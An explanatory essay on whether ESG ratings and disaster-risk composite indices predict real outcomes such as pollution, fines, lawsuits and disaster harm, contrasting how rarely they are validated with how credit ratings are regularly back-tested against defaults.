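*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) tested the environmental part of the ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings by KLD, an American company whose ratings then guided more than $10 billion of investment. KLD rated companies yes or no on seven "strengths", such as recycling and pollution prevention, and seven "concerns", such as hazardous waste and regulatory problems. Researchers commonly subtracted the concerns from the strengths to get one score.

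Chatterji and colleagues compared these ratings with official records for 588 large American companies from 1991 to 2003. They controlled for industry, year and company size, then repeated the test with each company's earlier record on the same outcome as a baseline. The table shows the outcomes associated with one additional concern, usually two years later.

| Outcome | One additional concern | One additional concern, with the earlier record as a baseline |
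|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Number of penalties a year (average 1.06) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | 16.6% | 16.1% |

All of these links were statistically significant. The total number of strengths did not significantly predict any of the outcomes. Even a strength in pollution prevention did not significantly predict less pollution or fewer violations, and companies with a strength in "beneficial products and services" later had more penalties and spills than similar companies. Strengths and concerns were also positively correlated, at 0.25, so subtracting one from the other hid useful information by giving a company with five of each the same net score as a company with one of each.

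Chatterji and colleagues compared KLD's ratings with emissions from the same year, so the emissions result is less of a forecast than it appears. They used the same year because the government published emissions data two years late, which meant KLD could not yet have seen the figures. The results for penalties and spills do concern later events.

KLD's ratings added very little to a company's past record as a predictor of its emissions. Industry, size and earlier emissions together explained 83.1 per cent of the variation in emissions, and adding all 14 KLD items raised this to 83.2 per cent. The concerns were still a reasonable summary of the pollution records for an investor with no access to them.

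KLD also missed many of the worst cases. It recorded a concern about emissions for 81 per cent of the companies with the highest total emissions, but for only 53 per cent of those with the highest emissions relative to sales. Chatterji and colleagues recommend giving past records more weight and replacing the yes-or-no answers with a finer scale.

The test was somewhat biased against the strengths, because every outcome it measured was a form of harm. A company that invents a cleaner engine might do a great deal of good without reducing its own fines. The data also left out foreign factories and suppliers. But neither limitation explains why praise for preventing pollution did not predict less pollution.

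### Lawsuits, carbon and repeated incidents

Later studies of other ratings and outcomes had mixed results. *The Retrospective and Predictive Effectiveness of ESG Ratings* (2025) covers companies in China's CSI 300 share index from 2016 to 2020. It uses a risk score from the Chinese rating company SynTao Green Finance and five measures of lawsuits in the following year.

Higher scores predicted three of the five measures: less money at stake in cases where the company was a defendant, fewer court judgments against it as a defendant, and fewer cases overall. One extra point on the 100-point scale was associated with about 5.5 per cent fewer judgments. (The article gives 5.73 per cent, but its own formula, 1 − e^−0.0569, gives 5.5.) The score did not predict the other two measures, the shares of money and of judgments in which the company was the defendant. These shares partly adjust for how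 often a company goes to court, so the score may have tracked how much companies litigate more closely than how badly they behave.

Past behaviour may also explain the successful predictions. SynTao gives considerable weight to negative events, and the study did not control for earlier lawsuits. A company could get a low score because it had many lawsuits this year, and then have many next year too. The KLD study shows how much difference such a control can make.

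*ESG Rating Divergence and their Predictive Power for Carbon Emissions* (Onuki and Dovidat, 2025), a master's thesis, examined 478 large non-financial European companies. It compared each company with itself over time and removed changes common to all companies in a given year. A one-point rise in the Refinitiv score was followed by about 57,000 tonnes more carbon dioxide the next year (p = 0.013), and by higher emissions relative to revenue. Bloomberg's scores had no significant link with either outcome.

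Heavy emitters may work hardest on their ratings because investors put pressure on them, so the result does not establish that better ratings cause pollution. The thesis also measures emissions in tonnes, so a few very large polluters could strongly influence the result. Onuki and Dovidat cite several Chinese studies in which better ratings went with lower emissions, and studies of airlines and steelmakers that found no link.

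The choice of rating also matters. Rank correlations between pairs of the five raters in the thesis ranged from close to zero to 0.60, after adjusting for Sustainalytics' scale, on which lower scores are better. The correlations for two pairs involving Sustainalytics were not statistically significant. If two raters barely agree about a company, they cannot both predict the same conduct well.

A company's record of incidents is a more direct predictor. Glossner (2021), in *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value*, used more than 80,000 news reports about incidents at American companies from 2007 to 2017, such as pollution, poor working conditions and anti-competitive practices. Companies with more frequent and severe past incidents had more incidents later. Glossner gives the example of BP, which had a refinery explosion, pipeline leaks and frequent safety violations before the Deepwater Horizon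 oil spill of 2010.

Glossner also found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies with many past incidents, so some evidently gave such companies fairly good ratings. But news reports are an imperfect record of conduct. Journalists may keep watching a company that has already been in trouble, which would make its incidents look more persistent than they are.

### Promises and conduct

Ratings predict conduct poorly partly because a company can improve its score by writing a policy. *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) uses monthly data from the rating company Sustainalytics between 2009 and 2019. Sustainalytics calculated each rating as a weighted sum of scores on dozens of criteria, and sometimes changed the weights.

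When Sustainalytics gave a criterion more weight, companies' scores on that criterion rose in the same month. For each extra percentage point of weight, the rise was about 14 per cent of a typical change in score. Few companies could cut pollution or reform their supply chains that quickly. Cornaggia and Cornaggia therefore isolated the part of each score that moved with the weights and checked whether it predicted better conduct. It did not predict fewer harmful incidents over the next year, and they found little evidence that it was linked to toxic releases over the next two years.

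They think companies influenced their own ratings. Sustainalytics sent each company a draft report and asked for comments and further information. The effect was strongest for criteria about preparedness, many of which depend on whether a company has a written policy on a subject such as data privacy or money laundering. It was also stronger for companies that had more to gain from a good rating because they had more ESG-focused investors.

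Sustainalytics may also have changed how it measured a criterion when it changed that criterion's weight. Cornaggia and Cornaggia point out that this would not explain why scores usually went up. Their test of conduct covers only the part of the score that moved with the weights, so it does not show whether the rest of the rating predicts anything.

*Tilting the wrong firms?* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2022) examined the overall ESG ratings of 7,232 companies worldwide from 2003 to 2020. It divided 169 indicators into promises (reports, policies, activities and targets) and results (measured performance and controversies). A company one standard deviation higher on promises had a Refinitiv rating 0.33 standard deviations higher, while a company one standard deviation better on results had a rating 0.05 standard deviations lower. MSCI and FTSE ratings also rose with promises, and either fell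 with better results or had no link to them.

On average, companies did not keep their promises, even after 15 years, although the results varied by subject. Companies followed through on managing wastewater, but not on labour practices or business ethics. For greenhouse gases, promises made eight to 15 years earlier were associated with worse results, while promises from the most recent five years were associated with slightly better ones, by 0.04 standard deviations.

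These findings depend on what counts as a promise. Bams and van der Kroft count safety training as one, although a company that trains its workers has already acted. Their data also come from Refinitiv, which has rewritten past scores, but they relied mostly on the individual indicators and found similar patterns with the other two raters.

### Large companies and news coverage

Company size can create an association between good ratings and bad news. Suppose a large company has ten times as many factories as a small one, all equally safe, and in one year the large company has ten accidents and the small one has one. If newspapers report 80 per cent of the large company's accidents and 20 per cent of the small company's, the expected numbers of reported accidents are 8 and 0.2, a ratio of 40 to 1.

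The large company also has more staff to write sustainability reports, and Onuki and Dovidat cite research showing that large companies tend to get higher ESG scores for this reason. Size is therefore a confounder, much as age was in the early tests of pandemic preparedness. Ratings and reported accidents would rise together even if the ratings measured safety accurately.

This problem affects Bams and van der Kroft's finding that a portfolio of the top-rated 10 per cent of companies in each industry had 217 per cent more controversies than the market as a whole. They tried to correct for size, but acknowledge that they could not remove the bias completely. The same portfolio also had 40 per cent higher emissions, a result that depends less on press coverage.

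### Risk to the company or harm by the company

The raters' main reply is that many ESG ratings measure financial materiality, meaning how much an environmental or social problem could cost the company itself, and do not claim to measure harm to society. The rating method that Sustainalytics introduced in October 2019, for instance, assesses a company's exposure to ESG risks and how well it manages them. A power station may legally emit carbon for decades at little cost to its owner, so a low-risk rating could be correct even though the emissions are high.

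This is a good objection to tests that use emissions, but a weaker one to tests that use fines and lawsuits, which cost companies money. It also replaces one testable claim with another. *Must social performance ratings be idiosyncratic?* (Svanberg, Ardeshiri and colleagues, 2023) cites a review that found little evidence that anyone can estimate financial materiality. Glossner found that companies with many past incidents later had lower operating profits, and that their shares trailed the market by about 3.5 per cent a year. A rating of financial risk should therefore give weight to a poor record, but raters disagreed most about these companies.

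Many investors also appear to read the ratings as measures of conduct. Bams and van der Kroft found that institutional investors that had signed the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment held about four percentage points more of a company's shares when its average rating was one standard deviation higher. Some of these investors may care only about financial risk, but an investor who wants to reward clean companies needs a rating that measures pollution.

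### Weights based on controversies

Svanberg and colleagues tried to build a social rating tied to conduct. They used statistical models to find the combination of indicators that best identified companies with many social controversies, such as accusations of child labour or tax fraud, whereas raters normally choose the weights themselves.

The models used 129 social indicators for 2,517 companies, together with seven general facts such as total assets and industry. A company counted as a poor performer if it had six or more controversies between 2009 and 2018, as 561 companies (22 per cent) did. The models were trained on nine-tenths of the companies and tested on the remaining tenth, in rotation. The most precise model was right about 84 per cent of the companies it labelled poor performers. Refinitiv's own social score hardly separated companies with controversies from those without.

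These results show that the indicators contain information that the usual weights waste, but not that the new rating can forecast controversies. Svanberg and colleagues say that forecasting was not their goal. They averaged each company's indicators over the same ten years in which they counted its controversies. A company accused of using child labour in 2012 may have adopted a policy against it in 2013, and the model could then associate the policy with more controversies. Testing on different companies does not remove this form of leakage, because those companies may also have adopted policies in response to controversies.

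Company size is another problem because the models could use total assets and market value to identify large companies, which attract more news. A forward test could fit the weights to indicators and controversies up to 2013, then use those fixed weights to predict controversies from 2014 to 2018. The rating would need to do better than a forecast based only on each company's size and earlier controversies.

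## Why most indices are never scored against results

Researchers have tested the best-known ESG ratings and country rankings many times, but most composite indices have never been tested. The clearest evidence comes from disaster research, where several reviewers have counted how many published indices had ever been compared with recorded harm.

### How few indices face a test

*A Comparative Analysis of Disaster Risk, Vulnerability and Resilience Composite Indicators* (Beccari, 2016) examined 106 methods published up to March 2015. Only five had any validation. Three were compared with disaster outcomes, one with ethnographic findings and one with answers to a wider set of survey questions.

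Moreira, de Brito and Kobiyama (2021), in *A systematic review and future prospects of flood vulnerability indices*, found 11 validated indices in 95 articles (11.6 per cent, though their abstract gives 13.7 per cent). Seven of the 11 used maps of flooded areas for validation. Such a map shows where the water went but not who suffered most, so it tests exposure more than vulnerability. Only three articles used flood damage.

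Validation is also rare in poorer countries. *The application of frameworks for measuring social vulnerability and resilience* (Ran, MacGillivray and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 68 studies and found claims of validation in eight. Some of the eight only compared one way of calculating the index with another, or asked experts whether the scores looked right. Four used recorded losses or damage.

| Field | Indices or studies reviewed | Any validation | Compared with recorded harm |
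|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster risk, vulnerability and resilience, to 2015 | 106 | 5 (4.7%) | 3 (2.8%) |
| Flood vulnerability, 2002 to 2019 | 95 | 11 (11.6%) | 3 (3.2%) |
| Social vulnerability and resilience in poorer countries, 1980 to 2017 | 68 | 8 (11.8%) | 4 (5.9%) |

Newer work seems to have the same weakness. *Identifying gaps in research on social vulnerability to floods* (Hamidi, Novo and Paavola, 2025) reviews 36 studies published between 2013 and 2023 and describes insufficient validation as common.

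These figures may understate how often indices are tested. They mostly count tests that builders ran on their own indices, and Beccari's count predates the tests of American vulnerability indices against Hurricane Sandy and against losses in the south-eastern states. Five of the 106 methods in Beccari's count also derived the index from a statistical relationship with past disaster impacts, although a good fit to past disasters does not show that an index can predict new ones.

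The reviews also mainly cover disaster indices. A 2008 catalogue cited by Beccari already listed 178 indices comparing countries on economic, political, social or environmental measures, and the reviews provide little evidence about most of them. Researchers probably test famous rankings more often, because anyone can download the scores and many people care about the result.

### What an audit checks

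Publishers who want an outside opinion can ask for a statistical audit. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which helped write the OECD handbook, carries out many. In *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024) examined INFORM Risk, which grades 191 countries by their risk of a humanitarian crisis. The index combines 74 indicators into three parts: hazards and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity. The audit was not fully independent, because the Commission runs INFORM jointly with United Nations and humanitarian bodies.

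The main checks were these:

1. **Data.** The auditors looked at how complete and recent the figures were. About 90 per cent of the data points were present, and 83 per cent of the data came from the last four years.
2. **Correlations.** Indicators in the same group should correlate with one another at between 0.30 and 0.95. Below that range, the group's total may hide what an indicator shows. Above it, the index may count the same thing twice. Of 41 pairs, 36 passed.
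3. **Structure.** Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation in a group of indicators. The auditors wanted one such sum to capture at least 65 to 70 per cent. Of 29 groups, 23 met the standard.
4. **Sensitivity to assumptions.** The auditors recalculated the index 5,000 times with different weights, estimates of missing data and details of the formula. Seventeen countries (9 per cent) most often landed in a different risk class from their published one. Iraq, for example, usually came out as "very high" instead of "high", and China as "medium" instead of "low".

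The simulations are useful to a donor deciding how much to trust the line between two risk classes. But the auditors varied each weight by only up to a quarter in either direction, and they combined the three main parts with a geometric mean in every run, so they did not learn how an arithmetic mean would have changed the results.

None of these checks compares scores with later crises. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek acknowledge that statistical soundness is "necessary but not sufficient" for a sound index. A separate study by Birkmann and colleagues did compare INFORM's vulnerability scores with disaster deaths.

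An index can pass such an audit and still predict nothing. Suppose the health agency scores countries on the quality of five written plans, for hospitals, vaccines, laboratories, borders and public information. Governments that are good at paperwork tend to write all five well, so each pair of scores correlates at 0.7. For n indicators that all correlate equally at r, the standard formulas are

share of variation captured by the first component = [1 + (n − 1)r] / n = (1 + 4 × 0.7) / 5 = 0.76

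correlation of each indicator with their average = √0.76 = 0.87

Both results meet the JRC's standards. The index is also very stable. Raising two of the weights by a quarter and lowering two others by a quarter produces scores that correlate with the originals at 0.998. But the scores may have no relationship with deaths if officials don't use their plans during an epidemic. The audit would not reveal this, because none of its figures depend on death counts.

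Statistical coherence can even conflict with prediction. In INFORM, the indicators for earthquakes, cyclones and coastal floods have almost no relationship with the total score, largely because conflict dominates the hazards section. Only five of the 21 correlations between the natural hazards are adequate by the JRC's standard. The auditors recognise that geography is the reason, since a landlocked country cannot have a coastal flood. They suggest grouping the hazards differently or counting only each country's three highest.

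The weak link with the total is a problem for anyone who uses INFORM's overall score to prepare for earthquakes, but the weak links among hazards are not a problem. A cyclone indicator may help to predict deaths from cyclones because it contains information that the other indicators lack, so removing it to make the index more coherent could make the forecast worse.

### Reasons for not testing

A shortage of outcome data cannot fully explain why tests are so rare. Many builders apparently stop once they have a map or a ranking, and skip even sensitivity analysis, which needs no outcome data because the builder only has to recalculate the index with different choices. Only 20 of the 106 methods Beccari reviewed came with any sensitivity or uncertainty analysis, and only one of those analyses was comprehensive. Moreira and colleagues found sensitivity analysis in nine of their 95 articles.

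Builders who want to test an index need an outcome to test it against, and their field may not agree on one. Vulnerability is not directly observable, so testers use substitutes such as deaths, damage or calls to the emergency services. Definitions also differ. Of the 46 studies in Ran and colleagues' review that were mainly about social vulnerability, 24 included the ability to recover or adapt and 13 did not. The speed of rebuilding would be a fair test only for the first group. *Operationalizing a concept* (Asadzadeh, Koetter and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 17 ways of measuring community resilience and likewise found no agreement on a standard procedure for building such measures.

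A poor choice of outcome can make a test worthless. Ran and colleagues found four studies that used recorded harm, and three of them relied on economic loss. The reviewers object that the most vulnerable people have the least to lose. A flood that destroys a poor family's $3,000 house causes a smaller economic loss than one that does $20,000 of damage to a villa, even though the poor family has lost its home.

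The choice of outcome also affects which indices pass, as Bakkensen and colleagues found in the south-eastern United States. An earlier version of their study, *Validating Resilience in the Context of Natural Disasters* (2016), recommends that builders state what an index is for and design it so that others can validate it. Disagreement about outcomes is therefore a reason to name one in advance or report several, rather than skip the test.

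The rarity of disasters justifies the lack of testing more for some indices than for others. If a neighbourhood has a 1 per cent chance of a severe flood each year, there is a 90 per cent chance that none will come within ten years. Most of the flood studies that Moreira and colleagues reviewed compare neighbourhoods, often within one city, so a test might take decades. An index that covers a whole country can usually be tested much sooner, because among 1,000 places with the same risk, about ten would flood in an average year. But somebody has to return to the scores after the flood, which may not happen when a researcher has drawn the map for a single article. Only eight of the 68 studies in poorer countries measured vulnerability or resilience in more than one year.

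By then, the scores may be impossible to find. Beccari found that many studies did not publish their full numerical results, and that seven of the 106 methods came with no results at all. The review excluded another 24 methods because they were too poorly described. If an index is regularly updated, a tester also needs a copy of the file from the right date. INFORM's developers, for example, update its data twice a year and review its method annually. Saving a copy takes almost no effort, so missing archives are the easiest of these obstacles to remove.

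Some publishers, such as the Fund for Peace with its fragility ratings, say their scores are not forecasts. Ran and colleagues go further and recommend that researchers stop trying to validate social vulnerability indices. In their view, the common frameworks make no quantitative predictions, so no outcome can contradict them. They would instead judge an index by whether its builders defend their assumptions, use well-established methods and account for uncertainty.

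Those are good standards, but the index of written plans could meet them. Ran and colleagues also report that the typical study claimed to be useful for deciding where to direct disaster prevention, emergency response or recovery work. That claim implies that the places with the worst scores will suffer more, or recover more slowly, in a disaster. Ran and colleagues accept deaths, illness and rebuilding times as rough evidence for or against an index and object mainly to treating them as precise tests, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

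Publishers also have little to gain from a test. A good result adds little to the reputation of an index that governments already quote, while a bad one could drive away users and funding. Nobody can count the tests that publishers ran but didn't publish, so the size of this effect is unknown. The company behind the MinervaScore did publish an unfavorable result, a correlation of practically zero between the score and later returns.

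Academic habits may matter as much as commercial interests. In 90 of the 106 methods Beccari reviewed, experts chose the variables, and many justified a choice by noting that earlier indices had used the same variable. So an indicator can spread from one index to the next without anyone checking whether it predicts harm.

### Why credit ratings are different

Credit ratings also combine many kinds of information into a score, although analysts' judgement plays a larger part in them than in most indices. S&P Global Ratings, for example, grades borrowers from AAA, the safest, down to D, for those that have defaulted (failed to pay a debt as promised). The large agencies regularly publish studies of how their grades performed. They group borrowers by their grade on a certain date, then count how many in each group defaulted over the next year or more.

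In S&P's long-run figures, well under 1 per cent of companies rated BBB default within a year, compared with roughly a quarter of those rated CCC or lower. Because each grade has its own default rate, investors can check whether the grades are in the right order and whether any default probability they attach to a grade is accurate. Much like index publishers, the rating agencies describe their ratings as opinions about relative risk and not as exact forecasts, but they and others still count defaults.

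Bank supervisors have made such comparisons central to their rules. In 2005 a group working under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, issued six principles for validating the rating systems that banks use for their own loans:

- Validation is fundamentally about how well the bank's estimates of risk predict, and how the bank uses its ratings.
- The bank itself has the main responsibility for it.
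- The bank has to keep repeating it.
- No single method is enough.
- It needs both statistics and judgement.
- Somebody independent should review the process and its results.

An audit like the JRC's provides outside review and combines statistics with judgement, but it does not test predictive ability, which the supervisors put first.

European Union law imposes a similar duty on credit rating agencies. A 2009 regulation requires their methods to be "subject to validation based on historical experience, including back-testing". Agencies must also supply data on their past performance to a central public database. The EU's 2024 regulation on ESG ratings is looser. It requires providers to use rigorous and systematic methods that they can justify, but a provider could justify its methods by explaining its reasoning, without comparing old ratings with what companies did next.

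Requiring credit rating agencies to back-test their ratings does not guarantee good forecasts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from American mortgages, and large numbers of them later defaulted or were downgraded. Past defaults were a poor guide because these securities were fairly new and most of their history came from years when house prices were rising. But the failure was obvious, because the ratings were dated and the missed payments were on record.

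### Which indices could have a similar record

Credit ratings are relatively easy to test because default is a fairly clear event with a date, thousands of borrowers have grades, and the agencies keep each borrower's grade history. Other scores share some of these advantages.

| Type of score | Possible outcome | Cases available for a test | Old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Default | Thousands of borrowers, with some defaults in most years | Dated history of each grade |
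| ESG ratings | Fines, spills, lawsuits | Thousands of companies | Dated copies of Refinitiv's scores on sale since 2021 |
| Business-climate rankings | Investment, new firms | Up to 190 economies a year | Yearly editions, with changes of method |
| Fragility rankings | New conflicts | A few new conflicts a year | Yearly editions |
| Pandemic preparedness rankings | Excess deaths | Many countries, but mostly one pandemic | Editions from 2019 and 2021 |
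| Local disaster indices | Deaths, displaced households | Many across a country, few in one city | Often unpublished |

ESG ratings come closest to credit ratings in how easily they could be tested. They cover enough companies for a yearly test, and official records of fines and spills already exist. People disagree about whether the ratings should predict harm to society or losses to the company. A provider could settle this for its own ratings by naming the outcome they should predict, and regulators could require it to do so.

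Fragility and preparedness rankings will never have as many cases, however carefully their publishers keep records. The publishers could still include a dated forecast in each edition, such as the number of new conflicts expected among the 20 worst-ranked countries, and report the result a year later.

Better record-keeping would help local disaster indices most. If index developers publicly archived their scores and methods on the day of publication, and named the outcome they expected the scores to predict, other researchers could test the scores against that outcome after the next flood.
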